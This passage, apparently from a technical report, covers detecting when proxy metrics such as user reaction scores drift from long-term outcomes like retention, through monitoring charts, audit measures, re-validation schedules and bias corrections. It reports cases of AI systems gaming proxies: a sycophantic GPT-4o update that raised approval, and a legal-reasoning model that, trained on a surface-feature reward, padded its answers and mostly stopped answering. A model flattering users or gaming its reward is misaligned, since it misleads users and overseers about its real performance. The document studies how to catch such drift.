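Raising the limit h from 4 to 5 nearly triples the average time between false alarms. It delays the detection of a large drift by two weeks and of a drift half as large by 11 weeks. With h = 4, a team that watches 50 independent charts should expect a false alarm about every seven weeks.

These figures hold only if the original forecast was right. If the validated slope was 0.1 too high from the start, every prediction for this change is 0.2 points too high, and the chart will raise an alarm after about a year even if nothing has drifted.

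### When people act on the predictions

In medicine, treatment that follows a risk score distorts monitoring just as it distorts refitting. Monitoring only untreated patients doesn't reliably fix this, because they are mostly people with low predicted risk, and the makeup of this group changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that a team can still use data from untreated patients if one of two conditions holds and the team monitors the risk among people with the same prediction, instead of an overall measure such as accuracy.

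The first is conditional exchangeability. Among patients with the same prediction and recorded characteristics, the decision to treat must be unrelated to what would happen without treatment. This fails if doctors notice something the records omit.

The other condition, time-constant selection bias, allows such differences as long as they stay the same size. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% do have that risk on average, but doctors treat those who look ill, so the risk among the untreated is 25%. If the average risk later rises to 40% and the risk among the untreated rises to 35%, both rise by 10 points, and the chart measures the drift correctly. If doctors also begin to treat more of the people who look ill, the risk among the untreated may rise only to 30%, and the chart shows half the drift.

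The chart is a CUSUM built from individual patients' data. In its simplest form, each patient contributes the outcome minus the predicted risk, so someone with a predicted risk of 20% adds 0.8 if they fall ill and −0.2 if they don't. The chart totals these contributions from each possible starting date to the present and takes the largest total, positive or negative. When the model's initial accuracy is uncertain, the method keeps re-estimating it from past patients only.

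The alarm limit is called a dynamic control limit because it changes over time. The computer repeatedly simulates outcomes for the patients who actually arrived, as if nothing had changed, and sets the limit so that only an agreed share of these simulated histories cross it. With 1,000 histories and a 10% false-alarm allowance spread evenly over 100 patients, one more history may cross the limit with each new patient. Because the simulations use the patients who actually arrived, the limit adapts if the mix of patients changes.

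In simulations, the false-alarm rate exceeded the 10% target when there were few initial data and approached the target as the amount of initial data grew. Doctors' trust in the model had little effect on detection when risks shifted similarly at both ends of the scale. When the largest shifts were among high-risk patients, greater trust delayed detection substantially, because doctors treated most of those patients and the monitor received no data on their untreated outcomes. Retraining the model also delayed or prevented alarms by correcting the drift before the chart had enough evidence to trigger one. Such a delay does no harm if the updated model is accurate.

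Feng and colleagues also ran the chart on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using past records from a San Francisco hospital. They trained the model on data up to May 2019 and began monitoring in mid-December 2019. The chart started to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. They suggest several possible causes, including new practices for giving anti-nausea drugs and a change in who had surgery during the pandemic. They had set the false-alarm probability at 20%, so the alarm on its own is only moderate evidence of drift. The method also assumes that outcomes arrive immediately, which is reasonable for nausea after surgery but not for 60-day retention.

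### Comparing six monitoring procedures

A follow-up paper asks what a hospital should monitor in the first place. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. The doctor can schedule a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one. They compare three criteria for raising an alarm:

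- **Average accuracy.** Too few of the patients predicted to return would do so, or too few of those predicted to stay away would stay away.
- **Accuracy by subgroup.** The same measures fall too low within any group chosen in advance.
- **Over-confidence.** Predicted risks are more extreme than actual risks in any subgroup, for example 90% where the truth is 75%.

Each of the three criteria can use either ordinary records, in which doctors decide freely, or data from patients assigned to follow-up at random, which makes six procedures. The tests also included a naive monitor that ignores the effect of treatment.

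The simulations covered 12 kinds of sudden drift, which differed in which treatment option and patients were affected and whether risk rose by 10% or 20%. The over-confidence criterion was consistently the most powerful of the three. The ranking of the other two depended on how widespread the drift was and whether it matched a monitored subgroup. The naive monitor was the fastest when the whole population drifted, but among the slowest in some other settings.

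Unlike the first two criteria, the over-confidence criterion needs no inverse weights. Those weights give more influence to patients who receive an unlikely treatment, so a patient who had a 5% chance of a follow-up appointment and got one counts 20 times. A few such patients can dominate the result. But an over-confidence alarm is harder to interpret, because the model may have been over-confident in a small group from the start.

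Randomising treatment sped up detection when the drift affected patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the drift affected those without one. Doctors already discharged most patients without giving them an appointment, so randomisation left less data on this group. For the over-confidence criterion, randomised data and ordinary records performed about equally well. Feng and colleagues therefore consider ordinary records with this criterion a reasonable choice for their example, provided that doctors don't act on risk factors missing from the records. Their evidence comes from simulations of one medical problem, and they recommend that other teams run their own.

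### Warnings before the outcome is known

All these methods require outcome data. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical delays before outcomes are known of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. In the meantime, a team can look for indirect signs of drift.

One sign that a proxy is diverging from the true outcome is that it stops moving with other proxies it used to track. Suppose that in past experiments each one-point rise in the assistant's reaction score came with a 0.5-point rise in the share of users who completed their task. If a new change adds 2 points to the score and nothing to task completion, the team should suspect, even before retention figures arrive, that the change made the assistant more flattering or the reaction button more prominent. Agreement between proxies is only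 weak evidence that they still track the outcome, because the same fault can raise both. In OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, approval and return rates rose together.

Counts of suspicious behaviours, such as the farewells at Meta and the clarifying questions at Cursor, are more specific. They can show a change within hours, and an engineer can read examples to find out why it happened. However, a team can only count behaviours it has already thought of.

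Disagreement between models can also serve as a warning. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a model whose last layer has a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. They draw many versions from that range and record the largest share of cases on which any one version disagrees with the main prediction. For example, if this share is below 6% in 95% of samples from familiar data, the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches 9% on a new batch of patients.

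Plausible models should agree where they have plenty of training data and disagree where they have to extrapolate. Comparing them works only under assumptions about how the population and the outcomes have changed. If all the models rely on the same outdated assumption, they will agree and be wrong.

Changes in the inputs are easy to detect but hard to interpret. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that losing a group of data columns may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in updating one variable may do serious damage. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test for input changes was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

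### Why proxy data alone are not enough

Even with improvements, these warnings cannot catch every divergence, because the same people can produce the same scores whether the effect slope is 0.38 or 0.08. When this happens, a monitor that uses only users' characteristics and scores is equally likely to raise an alarm at either slope. If the team has limited false alarms to 5% of unchanged years, the monitor will detect a fall from 0.38 to 0.08 only 5% of the time.

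*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a result of this kind for models that rank stocks. The argument applies only when the inputs stay the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a monitor without outcomes can detect drift if the inputs also change.

Monitoring unlabelled data can't establish the true outcome without further assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data can be identified only if assumptions about how the data changed determine the relation between inputs and outcomes. It also shows that two common assumptions can give different answers from the same data.

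A retention example shows how much the answers can differ. At validation, half of the users have high scores. Of these, 80% stay, compared with 40% of the low scorers, so overall retention is 60%. The share of high scorers then falls to 30%.

If people with a given score are still as likely to stay as they were at validation, retention is now 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%. Alternatively, the share of high scorers may still be two thirds among people who stay and a quarter among people who leave, as it was at validation. With retention r, the overall share of high scorers is then r × 2/3 + (1 − r) × 1/4, which equals 30% only if r is 12%. The scores are identical in both cases, so the team can't tell from them whether retention is 52% or 12%.

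Garg and colleagues also estimate a model's accuracy on new cases without knowing their outcomes. If the model is right on 90% of its validation cases, they find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. The share of new cases above that level is their estimate of the model's new accuracy. On standard image and text benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. They acknowledge that the method must fail for some kinds of change, and a team without outcomes can't be sure which kind it faces.

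Solozobov confirmed the limit on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. When he changed only the relation between borrowers' characteristics and repayment, none of his label-free measures changed at all. This was inevitable because none of them uses repayments, but the test shows that combining several such measures doesn't help.

A monitor that reduces the data to one number can miss a change even when it has the outcomes. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a dramatic change in two related variables that a standard sequential test doesn't detect, although the test uses the outcome and starts with a perfect model of the old data. Both variables shift in a way that leaves the distribution of the test's statistic unchanged. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) gives an example of an image monitor set up for handwritten digits that doesn't detect a selected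 mix of handwritten letters. An average shortfall has the same weakness when errors in two groups cancel.

### Monitoring with a few true outcomes

Since a team needs some outcomes, it helps to get as much as possible from a small number. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many that another model has guessed. In its basic form, the estimate of the error rate is

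guessed error rate on the unlabelled cases + (true error rate − guessed error rate) on the labelled cases

Suppose an automatic grader marks 8% of 1,500 answers from the assistant as wrong. Experts check another 100 answers and find 12% wrong, while the grader marks 9% of the same 100 as wrong. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%. This correction removes the grader's bias on average, even if the grader is poor, but a better grader makes the estimate more precise.

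The monitor raises an alarm once there is strong enough evidence that the average error rate since launch exceeds the original rate by more than an agreed tolerance. The guarantee against false alarms holds however often the team checks the results. In tests with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, the monitor raised alarms as follows.

| Test | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm, true labels only | Alarm, combined method |
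|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly noisy images | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Harder questions for a language model | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

On the images, a monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm. The combined method reduced the delay by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second, so the extra guesses help but don't replace labels. In the language-model test, the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

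This monitor averages since launch, so it is slow to detect drift after a long good period. If the error rate rises by 10 percentage points after a year and the tolerance is 2 points, the average takes another 13 weeks to exceed the tolerance. A CUSUM doesn't have this problem because its total can't fall below zero, so the good year can't offset later errors.

The method suits outcomes that are expensive but quick to obtain, such as an expert's grade. It can't shorten a 60-day wait to measure retention. The team could predict which of today's users will stay, but it would have to correct those predictions using data from people who joined at least 60 days ago. If the relation between the proxy and retention has changed since then, the correction is out of date too.

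### Audit measures

An audit measure is a second measure of the true outcome that nobody uses as a target. In schools, it could be a low-stakes test of the same material as the official exam. Suppose scores on the two tests used to rise together, point for point. If exam scores then rise by 10 points and scores on the low-stakes test rise by 2, about 8 points of the exam gain probably reflect preparation for that particular exam.

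*Better Call Reward* gives an example of a useful audit measure. In its legal-reasoning experiment, a reward for surface features rose while the true reward stayed near zero. The prompts asked for a yes-or-no answer at the end of each response, and the researchers compared these answers with the right ones without using the result in training.

| Measure on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
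|---|---|---|
| Responses that give an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The true reward gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, 50% of answers were correct and 40% wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were correct and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.04. The model had almost stopped answering, but the average fell only slightly because it was already close to 0, the reward for not answering. Counting missing answers would have revealed the problem at once.

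The model's responses grew until they reached the length limit, which could have cut off the final line, so the model may not have learned to avoid answering. It may also have kept its legal ability, but the 65.7% is based on about 35 answers, with a 95% interval from 49% to 79%. The experiment covers one model and one training run.

The researchers tried three other measures, and each had a flaw:

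- **A score for how lawyerly a response looks.** It ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training and then bunched near 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. It depended mostly on length, which the training reward also encouraged.
- **A check on the form of citations.** All 12 case names that it extracted after training passed. The check can't tell whether a case exists.
- **A "regret gap".** This is the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in true reward, rescaled by how the two moved together in the first tenth of training. It ended at about 1.1, which correctly indicated a divergence.

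The regret gap uses that first tenth as its baseline, on the assumption that the proxy had not yet drifted from the true outcome. But on a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, within the baseline period. A product team makes the same mistake if it sets the normal range for its charts after drift has begun.

An audit measure should therefore share as little as possible with the proxy. For the assistant, experts could review a random sample of conversations each month and judge whether each one solved the user's problem. With 1,000 conversations from each of two versions and a success rate near 70%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a serious decline, but not the small effects that most changes have on retention.

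The measure also loses its value if the team uses it to choose versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and each audit result has a standard error of 2 points. The best result will be about 3.7 points above the average by chance. If the team launches that version because of its score, it needs a new sample to find out how good the version is. After enough rounds of selection, the team needs a new audit measure.

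## When to re-validate, and on which experiments

An alarm gives a team reason to doubt its old effect slope. To estimate a new one, the team has to repeat the validation on recent experiments, which means waiting months for the true outcome and keeping some users on an older version. It can do this on a fixed schedule, after an alarm, or after each major change to the system, its users or its objective.

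### A fixed schedule

Suppose each re-validation costs C, and the losses from an outdated proxy start at zero and grow steadily. After t months, the company is losing dt a month because of wrong launch decisions. Over an interval of τ months these losses add up to dτ²/2, so the average monthly cost is

C/τ + dτ/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The derivative, −C/τ² + d/2, equals zero when

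τ = √(2C/d)

If a re-validation costs $90,000 and the monthly loss grows by $5,000 every month, the best interval is √(2 × 90 / 5) = 6 months.

| Interval | Re-validation, per month | Losses, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $30,000 | $7,500 | $37,500 |
| 6 months | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 12 months | $7,500 | $30,000 | $37,500 |
| 24 months | $3,750 | $60,000 | $63,750 |

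The team needs only a rough estimate of d. If the estimate is four times too high or too low, the interval will be half or double the best one, and the total will be only 25% above the minimum. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the total will be 74% above the minimum.

The outcome delay, L, adds a cost that no schedule can remove. When a re-validation ends, its slope describes users who joined L months earlier, so the monthly loss starts at dL instead of zero. The average cost becomes

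C/τ + dτ/2 + dL

The new term doesn't contain τ, so the best interval is still six months. With a two-month delay, the total rises from $30,000 to $40,000 a month. Only a faster measure of the outcome would reduce the extra $10,000.

Losses may grow slowly at first and then faster, because a small error in the slope changes only the closest launch decisions. If they grew with the square of time and reached the same $30,000 a month after six months, the best interval between re-validations would be about 5.5 months.

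Most evidence on such schedules comes from retraining models, which involves a similar trade-off. In an experiment in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), the best interval rose from 2 batches of data to 10 as retraining became more expensive. *ERRAND* (2026) studies when an AI agent should recheck what it has stored in memory. A schedule based on rates of change from earlier literature scored 68.3% when the agent's software tools changed slowly, but 46.7% when they changed ten times as fast. At the faster rate, rechecking eagerly scored 62.5%, and a method that didn't need to know the rate in advance scored 67.5%. Because a schedule can perform poorly when its assumed rate is badly wrong, a team should revise d after each re-validation, using the change in slope since the last one.

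### Waiting for an alarm

An alarm could save the cost of re-validating a proxy that hasn't drifted. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared alarms with schedules in 3,933 runs on one synthetic and two real data streams. Each policy could retrain a model up to 5, 10 or 20 times. One retrained at fixed intervals, another whenever the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third whenever ADWIN, a statistical test for changes in the error rate, detected one. These are the average accuracies after the drift began, on synthetic data and with a model that stayed fixed between retrainings:

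| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did significantly better than both alarms under sudden and gradual drift. The threshold's advantage under recurring drift was not statistically significant.

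The alarms did worse mainly because they used their retraining budgets badly. The threshold policy used 66–77% of its retrainings before the drift, in response to noise. ADWIN was not sensitive enough, and under gradual drift it used only 30% of its budget because the error rate never rose sharply enough to trigger the test.

These results probably understate what a well-designed alarm can do. The alarm threshold was only about 13% above the normal error rate, and a CUSUM chart with a higher limit would trigger fewer unnecessary re-validations. However, the study assumed that true outcomes arrive immediately, and Dasari expects alarms to perform worse when outcomes are delayed. The study also used a simple linear model, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to other systems.

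Dasari also found that a slow retraining process can silently cut the number of retrainings. If retraining takes 520 steps but is scheduled every 500, the process has to skip every second one, so only about 10 of 20 budgeted retrainings happen. Similarly, a company that plans to re-validate every two months will finish only one study every four months if each study takes three months and it can run only one at a time.

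When the model was updated slightly after every new case, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining. For a proxy, the nearest equivalent would be updating the slope each time a long experiment ends, instead of saving the results for a periodic study. The benefit would be smaller, because long experiments usually end much less often than new cases arrive.

Another weakness of alarms, which Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) point out in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, is that drift tests don't account for the cost of retraining, so they trigger it far too often when it is expensive. Their method forecasts the accuracy of current and future models from the records of 10 to 20 earlier ones, then weighs the expected gain from retraining against its cost. It did better than the existing methods they tested on five real and two synthetic datasets.

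They also prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings worth doing over T periods:

T − √(α/L′)

Here α is the cost of retraining as a share of what it would cost to get every prediction in one period wrong. L′ is the most that training on data one period newer can change the error rate. If α is 0.36 and L′ is 0.01, a company should retrain at most 12 − √36 = 6 times in 12 months. This limit is generous, since if each month of age adds one percentage point to the error rate, the interval formula gives √(2 × 0.36 / 0.01) ≈ 8.5 months between retrainings. The limit is more useful for ruling out retraining altogether. In this example, it falls below one retraining once α exceeds 1.21.

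### After a major change

The interval formula assumes gradual drift, but a launch can change the slope in a day. Suppose the slope stays at 0.38 until the company replaces the AI assistant's underlying model, and the outdated proxy then costs $30,000 a month. On a six-month schedule, the next re-validation starts an average of three months after the launch, by which time the company has lost $90,000. It loses another $60,000 during the two-month outcome delay. Starting a re-validation at launch avoids the first $90,000, which equals the cost of a re-validation in this example. Starting early would be well worth it if the losses were larger or the wait were longer.

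A new underlying model, a launch in another country and a new weight in the training reward are all reasons to re-validate immediately. Participants in the workshop Sigerson and colleagues organised also flagged new products and radical changes to existing ones as cases where even the short-run value of the outcome may be a poor guide to its long-run value. A company that releases a new model every few hours can't re-validate after each release, but it could do so once the accumulated changes pass an agreed size. It could also re-validate on a regular schedule to catch drift that has no obvious cause.

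Regulators also tie new evidence to changes in a system. In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration, describing the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Changes that follow an authorised plan don't need a new submission. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. Neither set of rules sets an interval for rechecking a proxy, so a developer has to justify its own.

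### Which experiments to include

A re-validation tests the proxy only on the kinds of change it includes. Participants in the workshop warned that a surrogate index learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for changes to a ranking algorithm. At least one participant thought broader measures could work across different kinds of experiment. Sigerson and colleagues suggest reconciling the two views by grouping experiments by the mechanism through which they affect the outcome. The assistant's team would then group changes that improve answers separately from changes in tone, even if the same engineers made both.

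In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) evaluated a new proxy at Netflix. They chose 123 past tests that resembled the future tests they wanted the proxy to inform. The most relevant tests were of changes within the product that aimed to increase engagement, such as better recommendation algorithms.

Repeating a few old experiments on the current system would make the comparison cleaner. If the same changes gave a slope of 0.38 two years ago and give 0.08 now, the difference can't come from a new mix of changes. But the repeated experiments don't show how the proxy performs on the changes engineers are making now, so the team also needs recent experiments.

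Old experiments make the estimate more precise but less current. Suppose two long experiments finish each month, each of which could estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.3, and the true slope falls by 0.01 a month. If the team averages the last m months, the standard error is 0.3 / √(2m), and the average is out of date by about 0.01 × m/2. The expected squared error is then

0.045/m + 0.000025m²

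The estimate's total error is smallest with a window of about ten months, when the standard error is 0.07 and the estimate is about 0.05 too high. If the slope falls twice as fast, the best window is about six months. Discarding all experiments older than three months would usually waste useful data, and keeping all of them would make the estimate misleading.

Teams also choose which experiments run long enough to measure Y, partly from early results and partly by judgement. If they selected only on the effect on the proxy, and the relation were a straight line, the slope would be less precise but still correct. Selecting on the outcome can badly distort it. Suppose four experiments have the following effects:

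| Experiment | Effect on score | Effect on retention |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | 0.08 points |
| B | 1 point | 0.68 points |
| C | 3 points | 0.84 points |
| D | 3 points | 1.44 points |

The slope through all four experiments is 0.38. If the team stops A early because retention looks disappointing, and D because it is an obvious success, only B and C remain, and the slope through them is (0.84 − 0.68) / 2 = 0.08. The team would conclude that its proxy had drifted, although the only change was in which experiments it stopped early.

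Sigerson and colleagues also note that few harmful changes are tested for long, so platforms have more evidence about predicted gains than about predicted losses and have to assume that the proxy works equally well for both. New experiments may also have short-run effects far outside the range seen in long-running experiments.

The team could avoid most of this bias by choosing at random, before seeing any results, which experiments will run to 60 days. It would sometimes have to end a harmful experiment early, and when it does, it should record the early ending and keep the experiment in the sample, because dropping it would bring back some of the bias.

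### Why the obvious regression is biased

Even with the right experiments, a team can't rely on the slope of estimated effects on Y against estimated effects on S, because both estimates come from the same people and so share sampling noise. If chance puts more users with free time into the treated group, its reaction score and retention will both look better even if the change did nothing. In the recommendation system that Tripuraneni and colleagues studied, experimental noise in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with noise in the long-term outcome.

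Placebo experiments show the problem. The team randomly relabels the users in each past experiment as treated or control, then calculates the "effects" on S and Y. The relabelled groups don't differ on average, so every true effect is zero. But plotting the estimated effects from many placebo experiments still gives a sloping line, because users with high scores tend to stay. The line has the individual-level slope, which was 1.18 when the assistant was validated, while the effect slope was 0.38.

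In real experiments, the naive regression gives a weighted average of the two:

naive slope = w × effect slope + (1 − w) × placebo slope

Here w is the share of the variance in measured effects on S that comes from true effects. The rest is noise. If w is 0.75, the naive slope at validation is 0.75 × 0.38 + 0.25 × 1.18 = 0.58.

A constant bias would do little harm to a comparison over time, but w depends on the sizes of the experiments and their effects. If only the score's own contribution to retention falls, drift lowers the effect slope and the placebo slope by the same amount, for example 0.3.

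| Situation | Effect slope | Placebo slope | w | Naive slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At validation | 0.38 | 1.18 | 75% | 0.58 |
| No drift, experiments three times as large | 0.38 | 1.18 | 90% | 0.46 |
| Drift, nothing else changed | 0.08 | 0.88 | 75% | 0.28 |
| Drift, true effects a third as large | 0.08 | 0.88 | 25% | 0.68 |

Larger experiments make the naive slope fall even though the proxy hasn't drifted. The last row is worse because the naive slope rises while the proxy loses most of its value. This case is also realistic, since changes to a mature product tend to have smaller effects than early ones.

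Running more experiments doesn't help. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that the expected covariance of the measured effects is

Λ + 4Ω/n

where Λ is the covariance of the true effects, Ω is the covariance of the metrics across users, and n is the number of users in each experiment. The number of experiments doesn't appear in the second term, so adding more only makes the wrong answer more precise.

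Shared noise can also make a proxy look worse. In Chou and colleagues' simulations, the true slope is 0.008, the placebo slope is 0.004 and w is one third, so the naive slope would be about 0.0053, a third too low.

The noise in the two measurements can also be independent. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers companies that test language models offline before launch and later measure how customers respond. If the errors in these measurements are uncorrelated, the placebo slope is zero and noise only weakens the observed relation. At a w of 75%, a true slope of 0.38 would appear as 0.29. A low correlation between offline tests and results after launch may therefore reflect noisy measurements rather than bad tests.

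### Removing the shared noise

The most direct remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. In the example at validation, give the noise in the measured effects on S a variance of 1, so that the true effects have a variance of 3. The measured variance is then 4. The measured covariance is 3 × 0.38 from true effects plus 1.18 from noise, or 2.32. Ordinary user records reveal both noise terms, so the team can calculate

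(2.32 − 1.18) / (4 − 1) = 0.38

Tripuraneni and colleagues do something similar with a hierarchical model, which estimates the distribution of true effects from the noisy results and the known size of the noise. They caution that their method may not work well in highly non-stationary settings. A team looking for drift should therefore fit such a model separately to older and newer experiments, or let the relation between the proxy and the true outcome change over time.

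Another remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into halves, A and B, and measure the effect on S in A and the effect on Y in B. The halves contain different people, so their noise is independent. This removes the shared noise but not the noise in S itself, whose variance doubles because each half has half the users. Regressing the Y effects in B on the S effects in A would give a slope of 3 × 0.38 / (3 + 2) = 0.23. To correct this, the team divides the covariance between the effects on S in A and Y in B by the covariance between the effects on S in A and S in B, which gives 1.14 / 3 = 0.38.

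Bibaut and colleagues use a jackknife, the extreme case of splitting. For each user, they calculate the experiment's effect from everyone else's data and pair it with that user's own data. This uses nearly all the data, and one person's noise never appears in both parts of a pair.

They also examine changes that affect the outcome directly, for example when slower answers reduce retention without affecting the reaction score. The corrected regression still finds the effect of S on Y if these direct effects are unrelated to the effects on S. If the changes that raise the score most also tend to slow the assistant down, the estimate is biased, and removing the noise won't fix that. Another of their estimators, LIML, generally gives a different answer when there are direct effects, so it is riskier for changes with side effects.

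Sigerson and colleagues list some simpler options, such as running larger experiments to reduce the noise, but platforms have a limited number of users to share among tests. A team can also use only the experiments whose effects stand out clearly from the noise, but the slope then depends on a few unusual changes and may not apply to small ones.

A team can also skip the slope and test the decision rule itself. Chou and colleagues ask how much the true outcome would have improved if a company had decided all its past experiments by a given rule. Because some versions win by luck, their cross-validation separates choosing a winner from measuring its gain:

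1. Divide the users in each past experiment at random into groups, for example ten.
2. Apply the rule to nine of the groups to choose a version.
3. Measure the true outcome for that version in the tenth group.
4. Repeat until each group has served as the tenth, then average over groups and experiments.

On the 123 Netflix tests, one rule chose the version with the highest gain on a new proxy, provided that the gain on either the old or the new proxy was statistically significant. Chou and colleagues estimate that this rule would have increased the total gain in Netflix's main long-term metric by about 33% compared with the existing rule. The evidence for an improvement is moderate, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. The rule looked far better than a simpler one that used only the new proxy, but the two were about equal under cross-validation.

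Cross-validation protects against noise but not against drift, because every group comes from the same past experiments. A rule that passes on experiments from 2024 can still lead to poor launch decisions in 2026. Chou and colleagues assume that the effects in one experiment don't depend on earlier launch decisions, and acknowledge that this could fail if those decisions radically change later experiments. A team that suspects drift should choose the rule using older experiments and measure its gain on newer ones, splitting the users within each experiment as before.

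### What a re-validation should report

A single slope can hide groups in which the proxy gives the wrong direction. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes reporting two more measures. Directional accuracy is the sign agreement between the proxy and the outcome across experiments. The fragility rate is the share of user groups within experiments in which the effect on the proxy has the opposite sign to the overall effect on the outcome.

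Amudala tested both on simulated experiments made from two public datasets. The Criteo data cover almost 14 million observations from an advertising trial, and KuaiRec covers 7,176 users of a video platform. The results below are for the best-scoring proxies, along with the accuracy of a rule that launches everything.

| Dataset | Experiments | Directional accuracy | Accuracy of launching everything | Fragility rate |
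|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 50 | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| KuaiRec | 30 | 97% | 97% | 68% |

The proxies were no more accurate than a rule that launches every change. The long-term outcome improved in all 50 Criteo experiments and 29 of the 30 KuaiRec ones, so a proxy that was positive every time would have matched these scores without containing any information. A re-validation should always report this baseline, because if 80% of a team's changes raise retention, a proxy that is always positive will have a directional accuracy of 80%.

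A more serious problem with the Criteo test is that its 50 experiments are random portions of one advertising trial, so the true effects are practically the same in all of them. The correlation of 0.42 between measured effects on the proxy and the outcome must therefore come almost entirely from shared noise, as in a placebo experiment. Amudala acknowledges that simulated experiments don't capture the variety of real ones, and recommends testing the method on companies' own records.

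The fragility rate can also miss groups for which the proxy fails, because it compares the change in a group's score with the change in overall retention. In the earlier example with a changing mix of users, a gain in the score raised overall retention but lowered it among experienced users. The proxy was wrong about experienced users, but the measure wouldn't count them as fragile because their score and overall retention both rose. The measure would also count a group as fragile if a change lowered both its score and its retention but raised retention overall, even though the proxy was right about that group. Amudala chose this definition because a product team makes one launch decision for everyone. To learn where the proxy fails, a team should compare the effects on score and retention within the same group.

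Small groups produce many wrong signs by chance. If the true effect in a group is as large as its standard error, the estimate has the wrong sign 16% of the time. Amudala doesn't correct for the number of groups tested, and some of KuaiRec's 68% may be noise. But chance alone can't easily explain a rate above 50%. Since the groups were roughly equal in size and the overall effect usually had the right sign, a few groups must have had much larger gains than the rest. The size of the effect in each group would therefore be more informative than a count of signs.

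*PROXIMA* also combines correlation, directional accuracy and fragility into a single score, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 that Amudala chose by judgement. A team tracking drift should report the parts separately, since a rise in one can cancel a fall in another in the combined score.

A re-validation report should state how large a drift the study could have detected. Sigerson and colleagues note that validations of surrogate indices often have little statistical power because long experiments are scarce. If the old and new slopes each have a standard error of 0.15, their difference has a standard error of 0.21. A test at the 5% level would detect a fall in slope from 0.38 to 0.08 only about 29% of the time. To detect that fall 80% of the time, each slope would need a standard error of about 0.076 or less.

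## Correcting, limiting or replacing a drifted proxy

If re-validation shows that the effect slope has fallen, the right repair depends on why it fell. For example, if the slope fell because the model flatters users, but the team blames a change in its user mix, the team will reweight its user groups and keep rewarding flattery.

| What has changed | Suitable repair | When the repair fails |
|---|---|---|
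| The size of the effect, in the same proportion for all changes | Recalibrate, using the new slope | The new slope is close to zero |
| The mix of users | Reweight the old group slopes | Slopes within the groups have changed too |
| Training or engineers exploit one path to a higher score | Patch the reward | Other paths stay open |
| The relation holds only near the range of the old experiments | Optimise less | Nobody knows where that range ends |
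| Higher scores now go with worse outcomes | Replace the proxy | The team has no validated alternative |

### What recalibration can and can't do

Recalibration is a standard repair for clinical risk models. *A multiple-model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* describes the usual method, which fits a line to new patients' data:

new log-odds = α₀ + α₁ × old log-odds

The intercept α₀ corrects predictions that are too high or too low overall, and α₁ corrects their spread. The patients stay in the same order of risk, so the model becomes no better at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

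For an effect slope, the intercept cancels out, so the team only has to replace 0.38 with 0.08. Changes to the AI assistant keep the same ranking by predicted benefit, but their predicted benefits are smaller relative to their drawbacks. If a change slows answers enough to lower retention by 0.3 percentage points, it has to raise the reaction score by 0.3 / 0.38 = 0.8 points to offset that loss at the old slope, and by 0.3 / 0.08 = 3.75 points at the new one.

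With a slope of zero, the recalibrated prediction is zero whether a change adds 2 points to the score or 10, so the score no longer helps the team choose between such changes. More data would only make the team more certain that the slope is zero.

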